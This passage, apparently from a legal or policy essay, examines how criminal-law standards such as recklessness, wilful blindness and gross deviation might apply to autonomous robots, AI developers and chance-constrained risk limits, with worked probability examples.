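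Perrier also treats using a high-stakes system without any certificate as an example of recklessness. This example fits conscious disregard less well, because a company that never tested its system may not have realised it was dangerous. Perrier gives a similar case as an example of negligence, in which a company trains a medical system mainly on one demographic group and never checks how well it works for others.

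A test based only on known error rates would give companies a reason not to measure them. Perrier addresses this through wilful blindness, the legal doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In one example, a data scientist sees signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial, and a manager tells her not to run a simple test that would settle the question. The doctrine covers this kind of deliberate avoidance, but it does not apply to a company that had no suspicions.

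If a court looks at the developer instead of the robot, the act it judges also changes. The robot chooses a route for one trip, with a 0.5% risk of a death, while the developer releases a robot that may make thousands of trips. Over 1,000 trips along route C, the chance of at least one death is over 99%. A developer who knows this can be almost certain that someone will die, which raises the same problem as the haulage company with careful drivers. The developer's awareness of this overall risk therefore does not directly establish recklessness about a particular trip.

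### Gross deviation and a sharp limit

Under a 1% chance constraint, a policy with a violation probability of 1.00% is feasible and one with 1.01% is not. The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold for recklessness, and an excess of a hundredth of a percentage point would hardly count as a gross deviation.

A test can't reliably detect a violation probability that is only slightly above a 1% limit. If the true probability is 1.01%, a designer needs about 2.7 million trials for an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is above 1%. Large excesses are much easier to find. A policy with a violation probability of 10% has a 95% chance of causing at least one violation in 29 trials, although a designer would need more trials to estimate how far the probability exceeds the limit.

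A designer could set a second limit, such as ten times the tolerance, and treat only policies above it as gross deviations. This would leave room for small errors, but it would still compare a policy with the designer's own tolerance, whereas a jury compares conduct with that of a law-abiding person. A robot with a tolerance of one in a million could exceed it tenfold and still be safer than a careful human courier. A designer who allowed a 20% chance of serious injury for parcel deliveries could stay within that limit and still deviate grossly from acceptable conduct.

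One of Perrier's examples shows why the multiple by which a failure rate exceeds its limit is not enough on its own to show recklessness. A manufacturer finds that 0.1% of its medical devices fail, twice the specified tolerance of 0.05%. Perrier argues that failing to act on this result would be reckless. That may be right for a device that keeps a patient alive, but the same doubling would be much less serious for one that counts steps.

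It is also unclear whether a machine's conduct should be compared with that of a reasonable human or a reasonable algorithm, and Ashton leaves the question open. He reports a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott to hold human drivers and automated vehicles to the same standard. That standard would become stricter as the vehicles improved, so a level of risk that is normal for human drivers today could eventually count as a deviation.
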